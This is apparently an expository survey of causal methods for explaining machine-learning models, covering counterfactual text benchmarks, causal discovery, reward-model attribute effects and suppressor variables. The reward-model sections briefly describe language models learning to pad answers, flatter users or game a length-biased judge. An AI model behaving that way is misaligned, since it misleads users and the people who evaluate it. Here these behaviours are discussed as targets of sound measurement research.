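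The benchmark has three data sets, each with about a thousand counterfactual pairs and texts of 300 to 350 words:

- interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether they will experience violence at work
- posts on a medical forum, from which it predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza
- personal statements from CVs, from which it predicts how good the applicant is

In the CV data, for example, education is

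0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). The other concepts are codes too, with 0 for women and 1 for men. Take a woman with a race code of 2, an age code of 1 and noise of 0.2. Her education is 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 = 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. To produce the counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change her gender to 1 and keep the noise. The result is 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. They recalculate everything that depends on education, and GPT-4o writes a new statement with the same persona and template. The two statements can therefore differ in several concepts, all of them consequences of the one change.

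Human editors could not have supplied this, because an editor asked to change an applicant's gender would change a few words and leave the degree the same.

A known causal graph also determines which variables a regression should include. To estimate the total effect of education on a classifier's output, an analyst should control for gender, race and age, which affect both education and the text. The analyst should leave out socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering and certificates, which education affects. An S-Learner with every label would hold those four fixed and miss the part of the effect that passes through them. CONEXP would instead count some of the effect of age, because older applicants in the benchmark have both more education and more experience. Toker and colleagues tested neither method, so regression on concepts has not yet been tested on the benchmark best suited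 to judging it.

### How the methods scored

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on texts from the simulated worlds, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions.

They turned order-faithfulness into a score. Each comparison takes one text, two possible changes to it, such as more education and more experience, and one of the model's possible answers. The explanation is correct if it identifies which change raises that answer's probability more. The score is the share of correct comparisons, so random guessing would give about 0.5 if there were no ties. The error in the table is the average of the three distances from CEBaB.

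| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness, violence | Order-faithfulness, disease | Order-faithfulness, CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Matching with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

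Rewriting performed worst here, although it was clearly the best method on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues think it did well on CEBaB because language models and human editors both rewrite text by making small edits. In their own data, the correct answer follows from equations that the rewriting model was never given. None of the four prompts they compared on the CVs scored above 0.58.

This explanation is plausible, but some of the gap could also come from differences in style that affect the classifiers. GPT-4o wrote both the true counterfactuals and the texts available for matching, while Gemini did the rewriting.

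Much of the last method's advantage may come from matching texts with a network that closely resembles the model being explained. The method looks for texts that a DeBERTa network, trained to predict the same label, represents similarly. Its error was only 0.16 when the model being explained was also a trained DeBERTa, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. Its order-faithfulness for GPT-4o was 0.70, barely higher than the 0.68 of a method that matches on the predicted probabilities of the concepts.

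Even this method can mislead an auditor. Work experience, education and race had the largest average effects on GPT-4o's assessment of CVs, but the method's top three were education, work experience and age.

### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

Because the equations are known, Toker and colleagues could also compare a model's response to a concept with the concept's effect on the outcome in the simulated world. They measure sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the possible answers. These are some of the results for workplace violence:

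| Concept changed | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5, trained on the data | Effect in the simulated world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Gender | 0.59 | 0.23 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| Age | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Type of nursing licence | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Years as a nurse | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Department | 1.20 | 0.23 | 1.31 | 1.23 |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, both from 2024, responded weakly to gender and age. On the CVs, their sensitivity to race, gender and age was also lower than the effect in the simulated world. Toker and colleagues suggest that the developers trained the models not to rely on demographic information.

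The table gives only limited support to this idea. GPT-4o responded just as weakly to a nurse's licence and experience, which no developer would have reason to suppress, and Llama-3.1 hardly distinguished between any of the concepts. Neither model had seen data from the simulated world, so neither could have learned how strong the effects there were.

GPT-4o's response to race is larger than the effect in the simulated world, but this doesn't show bias either. In the equations, race influences which department a nurse works in, and GPT-4o responds strongly to the department, so the 0.72 may be mostly a response to nurses moving from family practice to the emergency room. Testing whether GPT-4o uses race itself would require pairs of interviews in which race changes but the department doesn't.

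### What synthetic text costs

Toker and colleagues had 13 people check the texts. The checkers found 94% of the concept values stated or implied, but only 85% in the CVs. They rated how plausible each pair was as two versions of the same person's text, giving an average of 4.4 out of 5.

However, GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch and can introduce changes that don't follow from any equation. In one published pair, an applicant's socioeconomic background changes from low to medium, but the new statement also adds that she has led teams and increased client engagement. If a classifier rates the new statement higher because of these additions, the benchmark counts the difference as an effect of her background.

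The equations are simplified and partly invented. Toker and colleagues reply that this does not matter, because the benchmark measures effects on a model's output, and a model has such effects whatever the real world is like. This is a good defence of the benchmark, but it does not show that a method that performs best on text written by GPT-4o will also perform best on text written by real nurses and patients. The reversal between CEBaB and LIBERTy is a reason for caution.

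### When a concept is missing from the list

The analyst knows every concept in a simulated world, but outside simulations some are probably missing, and neither regression nor matching can control for missing concepts. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) uses causal discovery for this situation. Its algorithm, FCI, tests which variables remain associated when others are held fixed, then finds the causal graphs that could have produced that pattern, including graphs with hidden common causes. For each concept, FCI can indicate that it affects the output, that it is associated with the output only through a hidden cause, or that the data are compatible with either explanation.

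Sani and colleagues tested it on pictures of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. By construction, the classifier's output depended only on the two kinds of bar. Horizontal bars also made triangles more likely, raising the chance of one from 12% to 55% in pictures without a circle. They then deleted horizontal bars from the list of concepts to simulate a concept that nobody had thought to include.

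A regression on the three remaining shapes would get two coefficients wrong. Triangles would get a positive coefficient because they often appear with horizontal bars, which raise the output. Circles would get a negative coefficient because the triangle is a collider. Both horizontal bars and circles make triangles more likely, so among pictures with a triangle, those with a circle are less likely to contain a horizontal bar.

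FCI correctly inferred from the same three shapes that triangles do not affect the output. Circles make triangles more likely, so if triangles raised the output, circles would raise it too, but the output is unrelated to circles. The association between triangles and the output must therefore come from something other than these three shapes. FCI also correctly classed vertical bars as a possible cause.

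This reasoning requires a variable like the circle, which affects the suspect concept and has no other connection to the output. It also assumes that effects do not happen to cancel out. If triangles raised the output and circles directly lowered it by the same amount, the data could look the same. When the data contain no helpful pattern, FCI may leave every concept undecided, which Sani and colleagues consider an honest result. Even when FCI reaches a clear conclusion, it does not estimate the size of the effect, so it could not have produced a figure like BERT's 1.90 stars for food.

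The real images had no known answer to check against. For a network that sorts birds into nine groups, FCI most often identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as possible causes of the output. For a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, FCI identified fluid around the lung, collapsed lung tissue and a finding that radiologists call infiltration. These results make medical sense, but the analysis used only 240 X-rays, with labels extracted automatically from radiologists' reports. With so few images, failing to find an effect of lung nodules is weak evidence that there is none.

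FCI uses only the outputs for existing images, which suits an auditor who cannot make new ones. If someone can edit the image, a direct test is simpler. Sani and colleagues describe how Google's image-labelling service gave the label "gun" to a thermometer held in a dark-skinned hand. When users crudely recoloured the hand light beige, the label changed to "monocular".

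## Reward models: the effect of one attribute of a response

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other language models. People first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The reward model then learns scores r that make those choices likely, on the assumption that

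P(people prefer A to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training a reward model is therefore logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The finished model scores new responses, and the language model's training favours those that score well.

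Suppose people prefer helpful responses, and helpful responses tend to be long. A reward model could then predict most of their choices by scoring length, and a language model trained on its scores would learn to pad its answers. When *BiasReducer* (2026) edited reward models to depend less on superficial attributes, the language models trained with them became less wordy and less sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with the user). Developers therefore want to know whether a reward model responds to helpfulness or to something that accompanies it. Both are concepts, like the food rating in a restaurant review, so developers can't test this by changing a single input.

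### Comparing average rewards

The usual check is to label each response as helpful or not and subtract the average reward of the unhelpful responses from that of the helpful ones. This is a regression on one yes-or-no variable, because the least-squares line passes through both groups' averages and its slope is the difference between them.

Take a reward model that gives 3 points to every long response and 1 point to every short one, and ignores helpfulness:

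| | Long | Short | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 helpful responses | 80 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 100 unhelpful responses | 30 | 70 | 1.6 |

The difference is 1.0, although helpfulness has no effect. The omitted-variable formula also gives a bias of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, because a long response gets 2 more points and long responses are 50 percentage points more common among helpful responses than among unhelpful ones. Adding length to the regression would reduce the coefficient of helpfulness to zero. But helpful responses may also differ in tone, formatting and spelling, and nobody can be sure of having listed every difference.

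The prompts are another source of bias. Adding 5 points to the reward of every response to one prompt does not change the differences between those responses, so the training data cannot determine such offsets. If helpful responses are more common for prompts with high offsets, the raw comparison includes the offsets in the estimated effect of helpfulness. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the offset.

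### Rewriting each response twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to create such pairs. The naive method is to have the model change one attribute and then compare the rewrite's reward with the original's. But GPT-4o, the model used in the paper, also corrects typos and tidies the prose when told to change nothing else. Suppose this polishing adds 0.3 to the reward and the attribute's true effect is 0.5. If the original lacks the attribute, the rewrite adds both the attribute and the polish, so the estimated effect is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If the original has the attribute, the rewrite removes it but still adds the polish, so the estimate is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

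RATE removes the artefact with a second rewrite:

1. Label each response as having the attribute or not.
2. Ask the language model to switch the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to switch the attribute back in the rewritten text.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the reward of the version without the attribute from the reward of the version with it.
5. Average these differences.

The reward model scores only versions that the language model has rewritten, never the original response. Both versions in each comparison are therefore polished, and the 0.3 from polishing cancels.

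One film review in the paper begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scores −7.6. The attribute studied is whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. The first rewrite starts with "Great" and the second starts with "It" again. Neither has typos, and both score −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests no effect.

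Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the average causal effect under two assumptions. First, the unintended changes must follow the same distribution whichever way the attribute is switched. Second, the reward must be a sum, A + B, in which A depends on the attribute and on whatever rewriting leaves alone, and B depends on the features that rewriting may disturb. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

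A(with) − A(without) + E[B] − E[B] = A(with) − A(without)

The second assumption rules out interactions like the one in the lender's AND function. If a reward model gives a point only to responses that are both helpful and free of typos, and 40% of the originals are free of typos, the average effect of helpfulness on the originals is 0.4. Rewriting removes the typos, so RATE would estimate the effect as 1. As with LIME, its estimate is an average over texts the explainer produced.

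RATE reports three averages of the attribute's effect on reward. The average over responses that have the attribute measures how much reward they would lose without it, and the average over responses that lack it measures how much they would gain with it. The average over all responses weights these two by the size of each group. A developer who worries that training will teach a chatbot to pad short answers needs the second average, because it covers the answers that padding would change. In the paper's comparisons, the three averages often differ considerably.

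### Tests with a known answer

In the first test, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that start with a vowel. As they misspelled more words, the raw difference and the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

The second test used a sentiment classifier as the "reward model" and review length as the attribute. Such a classifier should hardly respond to length. Across eleven selections of about 9,000 reviews, the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. The raw difference rose steeply, but RATE stayed near zero and the single-rewrite estimate drifted only slightly below it. In the last selection, every long review is positive and every short one is negative, so overlap fails and no regression could separate length from sentiment.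 Rewriting still can, because it creates the short positive reviews that the data lack.

A third test measured the effect of helpfulness on the scores of ArmoRM, a general reward model, using 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer data set. The true effect is unknown, but it should not change when the researchers select the data so that helpful responses are also more complex. The raw difference in scores grew as the correlation between helpfulness and complexity increased, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant.

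These tests are good evidence that RATE resists correlations in the data. They are weaker evidence about how it handles attributes that are hard to switch, because a review's first word is easy to change and change back.

### What RATE found in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then compared RATE with the raw difference on leading reward models of 2024. The raw difference gave much larger effects than RATE did for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that "length bias", a well-known complaint about reward models, may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct the length bias of another, FsfairX. Under RATE, the improvement looks smaller than under the raw difference, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

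The true effect is unknown here, so a difference between the methods' estimates could come from bias in either. The examples in the paper's appendix give some reason to suspect that RATE's estimate for helpfulness is biased. One response summarises a conversation about treatments for anxiety and scores 0.164 on ArmoRM. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote "There are pills and talking", which scores 0.047. Asked to make that helpful again, GPT-4o could not recover the lost information and instead asked the user for more details, which scores 0.040. RATE counts this as a small negative effect of helpfulness. For three of the seven helpful responses in that sample, the "restored" version scored below the unhelpful one. Seven examples are too few to show how large the problem is, but deleting information is generally easier than restoring it, so the first assumption fails and RATE will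 tend to underestimate the effect of any attribute that consists of information.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. GPT-4o made an answer about a criminal justice degree negative by changing what the degree is "able to" do to what it is "unable to" do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 after the second rewrite. This is the largest difference among the published sentiment examples from that data set, and it probably reflects accuracy as much as sentiment. Some of RATE's larger effects for sentiment may come from such cases.

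Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instructions until the rewrites change the intended attribute. The instruction also defines the attribute. If it asks for a more helpful response "providing additional relevant information", the rewrite will be longer, and the estimated effect of helpfulness will include any effect of the extra length on the reward.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the same double rewriting to test four newer reward models and three language models that act as judges. They always started from a plain response and exaggerated one attribute, so their results correspond to RATE's average for responses that lack the attribute. The models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version with lists 89.5% of the time. A model unaffected by an attribute would choose each version half the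 time, so length had an effect, but a much smaller one than lists.

They also asked people to judge 100 pairs for each attribute, which shows whether an effect is a fault. The reward models' strong preference for lists largely matched people's. The models also preferred jargon and vague answers, but for each of these their choices differed from the human majority's more than half of the time.

All of these models have successors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family led the RewardBench2 leaderboard in March 2026. The particular effects were therefore measured on outdated models, but the method is still usable.

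### Controlling for length in AlpacaEval

Rewriting changes the length of a response while keeping the rest the same. A common alternative is to use regression to hold length fixed. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo as a judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Because the judge favours long answers, a model can raise its win rate by writing more.

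Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression in which the log-odds of a win are the sum of three terms:

- a constant for the model being tested, compared with the baseline
- a coefficient times tanh(d), where d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, and tanh flattens out so that very large differences count for little more than large ones
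- a term for how difficult the instruction is

They then set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities. The table shows the effect on GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the baseline, when its prompt asks for shorter or more detailed answers.

| | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |

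Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The raw win rate needs no backdoor adjustment, because every model gets the same instructions and nothing confounds the model's effect on the verdict. Length is a mediator, since the choice of model affects length, which affects the judge's verdict. A regression that controls for length therefore fails the backdoor criterion for the model's total effect on the verdict. Dubois and colleagues control for length because they want only the part of a model's advantage that does not pass through it.

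That aim requires instead that nothing outside the regression affects both the length of an answer and the judge's verdict. The content of the answer almost certainly affects both. An answer that makes five good points is longer than one that makes two, and also better, so the length coefficient includes part of the effect of the extra points. In an extreme case, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

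The data may also lack overlap. The regression can estimate a model's length coefficient only if that model sometimes writes more than the baseline and sometimes less. If a model always writes twice as much as the baseline, its win rate at equal length is an extrapolation. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not check for overlap, and suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers when it is missing.

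The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena shows that the adjustment is useful for ranking models. It doesn't show that the length coefficient measures a causal effect, because a biased coefficient could still move the rankings in the right direction. The remaining gap between 41.9% and 50.0% may exist because the regression removed too little of the length effect or because the concise answers really were worse.

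### Regressing preferences on features

Researchers use similar regressions to find out what people and AI judges reward. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven data sets of human choices. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two texts into a few recognisable features. It found 32 features in each data set, and a language model described them in words. For each feature, a logistic regression predicted people's choices from that feature and the difference in length. In the data from Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's chance of being chosen by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31 points.

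Each of these regressions controls for length but not for the other features, so the estimated effect of refusals may include the effects of whatever usually accompanies them. In another data set, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The annotators leaned left or centre, so they probably didn't object to sustainability itself. The likely reason is that it had little to do with what the prompts asked.

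Movva and colleagues say in a footnote that they cannot be sure the features cause people's choices, but that a model can learn a feature whether or not it causes them. This is a good reason to treat the coefficients as a warning about what a reward model may learn. They tested one such warning by flipping the labels on Arena examples where people had voted against refusals. A reward model trained on the relabelled data scored 37 points higher on a safety benchmark. The test shows that those labels affect the reward model, but it doesn't show what the voters disliked.

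Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, control for much more. They used 29,347 ratings in which 1,396 people scored responses from 21 language models. They compared only responses to the same prompt and adjusted for eleven other features, the model that wrote each response and the response's position on the screen. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. In later turns of the conversations, where people rated two responses from the same model, the difference was only 1.84 points. Differences between models that the features don't capture may explain part of the drop, though the later turns also differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues describe their results as associations and call for an experiment that varies the features directly.

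Sycophancy is especially hard to isolate. In *PRISM-X* (2026), adding length to the regression reduced the coefficient of sycophancy on one measure of preference from 2.73 to 2.25. Length may be a confounder, or it may be a consequence of sycophancy, since praise takes words. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that AI judges give longer responses higher sycophancy scores. It could not separate these explanations and recommends a study that holds length fixed by construction. Whether the user is right also matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that people's preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, so a single coefficient combines a preference for flattery with a preference for correct answers.

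Experiments on AI judges are cheaper than experiments on people. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between 27,734 pairs of responses, and regressed the choices on features while controlling for length. All three models favoured responses that stress concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility, whereas people tended to prefer the reverse. These results are regression coefficients estimated from existing responses. Rewriting some responses to be more or less concrete and running the judges again would have tested directly whether concreteness affects their choices.

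*UNMASK* (2026) is designed to verify suspected shortcuts on a target classifier, but its analysis of the preference benchmark RewardBench2 had no target model. The odds ratio of 161 it reports for apologetic refusals among the safety prompts therefore describes the benchmark's labels, not the behavior of any reward model.

Of these studies, Bharadwaj and colleagues' comes closest to checking such associations by intervention. They measured how strongly each of their five attributes correlated with people's choices in 2,500 existing training examples, and again in the rewritten pairs. The correlations were about the same for length, vagueness and sycophancy, but in the rewritten pairs the correlation was much higher for lists and lower for jargon. When only one of two responses in the training data had jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time, but they liked jargon less in the rewritten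 pairs, where little else differed. The two sets contain different prompts, and an exaggerated attribute is easier to notice, so confounding may not explain the whole change.

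## Suppressor inputs and customer retention: from the network to the world

A coefficient can measure a network's response to an input exactly and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) retells a case from medicine in which a program trained to predict deaths from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A doctor who concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk might send home the patients who most needed hospital care.

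Asthma at least matters to survival. A network may also rely heavily on an input that is unrelated to what it predicts.

### An input that cancels noise

Suppose a network estimates the activity s of one region of the brain from two sensors. The first sensor picks up the activity plus some interference d, and the second picks up only the interference:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best predictor of s is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly, so its weights are 1 and −1. Because the function is linear, a regression of the output on both inputs recovers these weights exactly, and raising x₂ by one unit with x₁ held fixed lowers the output by 1. But x₂ is uncorrelated with s, because the activity and the interference are independent. It is a suppressor, an input unrelated to the target that a model uses to cancel noise in another input.

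The second sensor helps only when combined with the first, because x₁ is a collider, meaning that both s and d affect it. If x₁ is 7 and we learn that the interference is 5, we know that the activity is 2.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, and a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Suppose the baseline rises by half a point a year and the disease depends on how far a patient's pressure exceeds it. The best predictor then subtracts half a point from the patient's blood pressure for every year of age, although old and young patients are equally likely to be ill. Someone who took age's coefficient of −0.5 as a fact about the disease would wrongly conclude that ageing protects against it.

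A suppressor can even get the largest weight. In another of their examples, the target is −1 or 1, x₁ is the target plus noise, and x₂ is nothing but noise that has a correlation of c with the noise in x₁. If the two noises have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c · σ₁ / σ₂

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this ratio is −1.01, so the uninformative input gets a weight slightly larger in magnitude than the informative one.

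### Turning weights into patterns

In 2014 Stefan Haufe and six co-authors, who were analysing brain recordings, proposed a remedy for linear models. The weights are a recipe for computing the estimate from the inputs. To interpret a model, they argued, one should go the other way and ask how each input varies with the estimate. For a model with one output ŷ, the resulting pattern is

a = Σw / var(ŷ)

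where w is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, a table of every input's variance and its covariance with every other input. Multiplying row j of Σ by the weights gives cov(xⱼ, ŷ). Each entry of the pattern is therefore the slope from regressing one input on the output.

For the two sensors, let S be the variance of the activity and D the variance of the interference. Then var(x₁) = S + D, while var(x₂) and cov(x₁, x₂) both equal D. The two entries of Σw are

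(S + D) × 1 + D × (−1) = S

D × 1 + D × (−1) = 0

The output is s, with variance S, so the pattern is (1, 0). These are the coefficients of s in the original equations, since the first reading contains s once and the second does not.

The second entry is exactly zero only if the model subtracts the right amount of the second sensor. If training had stopped at a weight of −0.9, the output would be s + 0.1d. With S and D both equal to 1, the pattern would be about (1.09, 0.10). The second entry is correctly nonzero because the interference left in the output correlates with the second sensor.

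Each entry of a pattern is an unadjusted association, so it has the weakness that the 2019 objection attributes to regression. If a network scores loan applicants on income alone, and income and savings each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 1 and 0 but the pattern is (1, 0.8). The entry for savings is nearly as large as the entry for income, although changing savings never changes the score. For the first lender's function, 2x₁ + 3x₂, the entries of Σw are 4.4 and 4.6, and 4.4 was also the slope on income when the analyst's file had no savings column. An analyst who switches from weights to patterns removes suppressors by no longer controlling for the other inputs.

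A pattern also does not show the direction of causation. A symptom of a disease can have a large entry in the pattern, but treating the symptom may not affect the disease.

### Is weight on a suppressor an error?

Haufe and colleagues want explanations to give an input nonzero importance only if it is statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property and present it as necessary but not sufficient for the ways people use explanations. LIME, Integrated Gradients, partial dependence plots and SHAP all lack this property.

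Switching SHAP from marginal to conditional averages does not help. Suppose s and d are Gaussian with variance 1. If s = 2 and d = 1, then x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The marginal Shapley values are 3 and −1, and the conditional values are 1.75 and 0.25. Knowing x₂ alone leaves the expected output at zero, but knowing x₂ as well as x₁ raises it from 1.5 to 2, so the conditional value for x₂ is the average of 0 and 0.5.

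The argument against crediting suppressors is that it can mislead people who act on explanations. A radiologist who sees that a model relies on healthy tissue may reject a good model. A geneticist may spend years on a gene that has nothing to do with the disease. Someone advising a patient may recommend a change that lowers the predicted risk but not the actual risk. The usual checks would not catch these mistakes, because deleting a suppressor makes predictions worse and so appears to confirm that it matters. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when an analyst shuffles one column, credits the suppressor even though the pattern gives it no credit.

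However, x₂ does change the output. If a fault makes the second sensor read 5 units too high, every estimate falls by 5. An engineer who maintains the sensors needs to know this, but could conclude from a pattern of (1, 0) that the second sensor can safely fail. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the target. The weight of −1 is correct by the first definition and a false positive only by the second.

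Haufe and colleagues answer this with an example much like the two sensors, in which a real-world change to the suppressor would not affect even the model's output. Stronger interference raises both readings equally, so the difference between them stays the same. In the terms used for the pay network, the interference has a direct effect of −1 on the output through the second input and an indirect effect of +1 through the first, for a total effect of zero. This is right for interference, but the coefficient of −1 correctly describes a different intervention, a fault in the second sensor that changes only that sensor's reading.

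The disagreement matters in hiring. Suppose men score on average five points higher than women on an aptitude test, for reasons unrelated to how well they do the job, and a network that rates applicants subtracts five points from men's scores. Haufe and colleagues warn that a large weight on a protected attribute may only mean that the model is removing variation due to that attribute, as it is here. But the pattern for sex would be zero, so an auditor who saw only the pattern would not learn that a man and a woman with the same test score get different ratings. She needs the weight to find out how the network adjusts for sex and knowledge of the test to judge whether the adjustment is fair.

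### PatternLocal

The 2014 formula applies to linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend it to neural networks with a method called PatternLocal, which corrects a linear surrogate for one prediction:

1. Fit a surrogate around the case with LIME, Kernel SHAP or a similar method, and call its weights w.
2. Take real cases from the training data and simplify each one as the surrogate did, for instance into superpixels. Call the result h(x), and compute the surrogate's output for it, ỹ = w · h(x).
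3. Weight the real cases by how close they are to the case being explained, and find the coefficients u that best reconstruct h(x) from ỹ.

The last step minimises

E[ π(x) · ‖h(x) − u·ỹ‖² ] + λ‖u‖²

where π is the closeness weight and λ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps the estimates stable. If all the variables have an average of zero, the solution is

aⱼ = cov(hⱼ, ỹ) / ( var(ỹ) + λ )

with the covariance and variance computed using the closeness weights. This is the 2014 pattern for a small neighbourhood, with some shrinkage.

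The two regressions use different data. LIME's altered copies lack the correlations between inputs, so its weights can measure effects. PatternLocal then uses real cases because their correlations show which inputs are suppressors. Gjølbye and colleagues regress on the surrogate's output instead of the true label, because a regression on the label would explain the prediction task and not the network.

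They illustrate the method with a problem that no linear model can solve. There are two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and interference d, and the three inputs are

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The label is positive if the signals have the same sign and negative otherwise. The best classifier cancels the interference twice and takes the sign of

(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂

Near a particular case, the slopes of this product in the three inputs are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. For a case with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, they are 1, 2 and 1, so an ordinary local surrogate gives the interference as much weight as x₁. If the interference has variance σ², its covariance with the surrogate's output is

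1 × σ² + 2 × (−σ²) + 1 × σ² = 0

The same calculation gives 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so the pattern is proportional to (1, 2, 0). This result holds for every case because the three slopes always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. In a simulation with 2,500 cases, PatternLocal gave x₃ almost no importance, while LIME, Kernel SHAP and the plain gradient gave it substantial importance.

The derivation by Gjølbye and colleagues has a gap, because it allows any closeness weights that depend only on distance but uses the covariances of the whole data set, which the weighting changes. Suppose the interference has a variance of 1 and the weights follow a bell curve around the case. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, the pattern is proportional to (1.27, 2, 0.36), and if it has a standard deviation of 0.5, to (1.19, 2, 0.65). As the neighbourhood shrinks, the inputs become uncorrelated within it, and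 the pattern approaches the surrogate's weights of (1, 2, 1). PatternLocal therefore removes a suppressor fully only when its neighbourhood includes cases far enough away to show the correlation, which limits how local the explanation can be.

### Tests on images with known answers

XAI-TRIS is a benchmark of simple images made for testing explanations in the presence of suppressors. Each image contains shapes like the pieces in Tetris, on a noisy background. In the version that Gjølbye and colleagues used, there were 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. The shapes determine the class in three ways:

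- In the linear task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other.
- In the XOR task, both shapes appear, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.
- In the rigid task, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.

The noise is either independent in each pixel or smoothed so that neighbouring pixels share it. Smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors, because a network can use them to estimate the noise covering the shape and subtract it.

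An explanation should highlight the pixels of the shape. Gjølbye and colleagues measured the share of importance that fell outside the shape, and the earth mover's distance, which is how far the importance would have to move to lie entirely on the shape. PatternLocal did better than all the other methods on the XOR and rigid tasks, except on the rigid task with smoothed noise, where it beat the other explanation methods but matched or did worse than Sobel and Laplace filters.

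These filters detect edges in an image without using the network. They score well on the benchmark because the shapes have sharp outlines and the smoothed noise does not. Since they would produce the same picture for any network, they cannot explain this one. A good score therefore shows that a method finds the shape, but not necessarily that it explains the network's answer.

A further experiment gives better evidence that PatternLocal works for the intended reason. Gjølbye and colleagues kept the total noise fixed on the XOR task and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise, which made suppressors more important. The other methods got worse, while PatternLocal's errors hardly changed.

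The comparison does favour PatternLocal in one respect, because it had more settings to tune than the other methods. It had four, LIME had one, and several of the others had none. The researchers tried up to 200 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one whose explanations came closest to the true shapes on a separate set of images. The XOR example shows that the bandwidth matters, but nobody could tune it this way outside a benchmark, where the true shapes are unknown.

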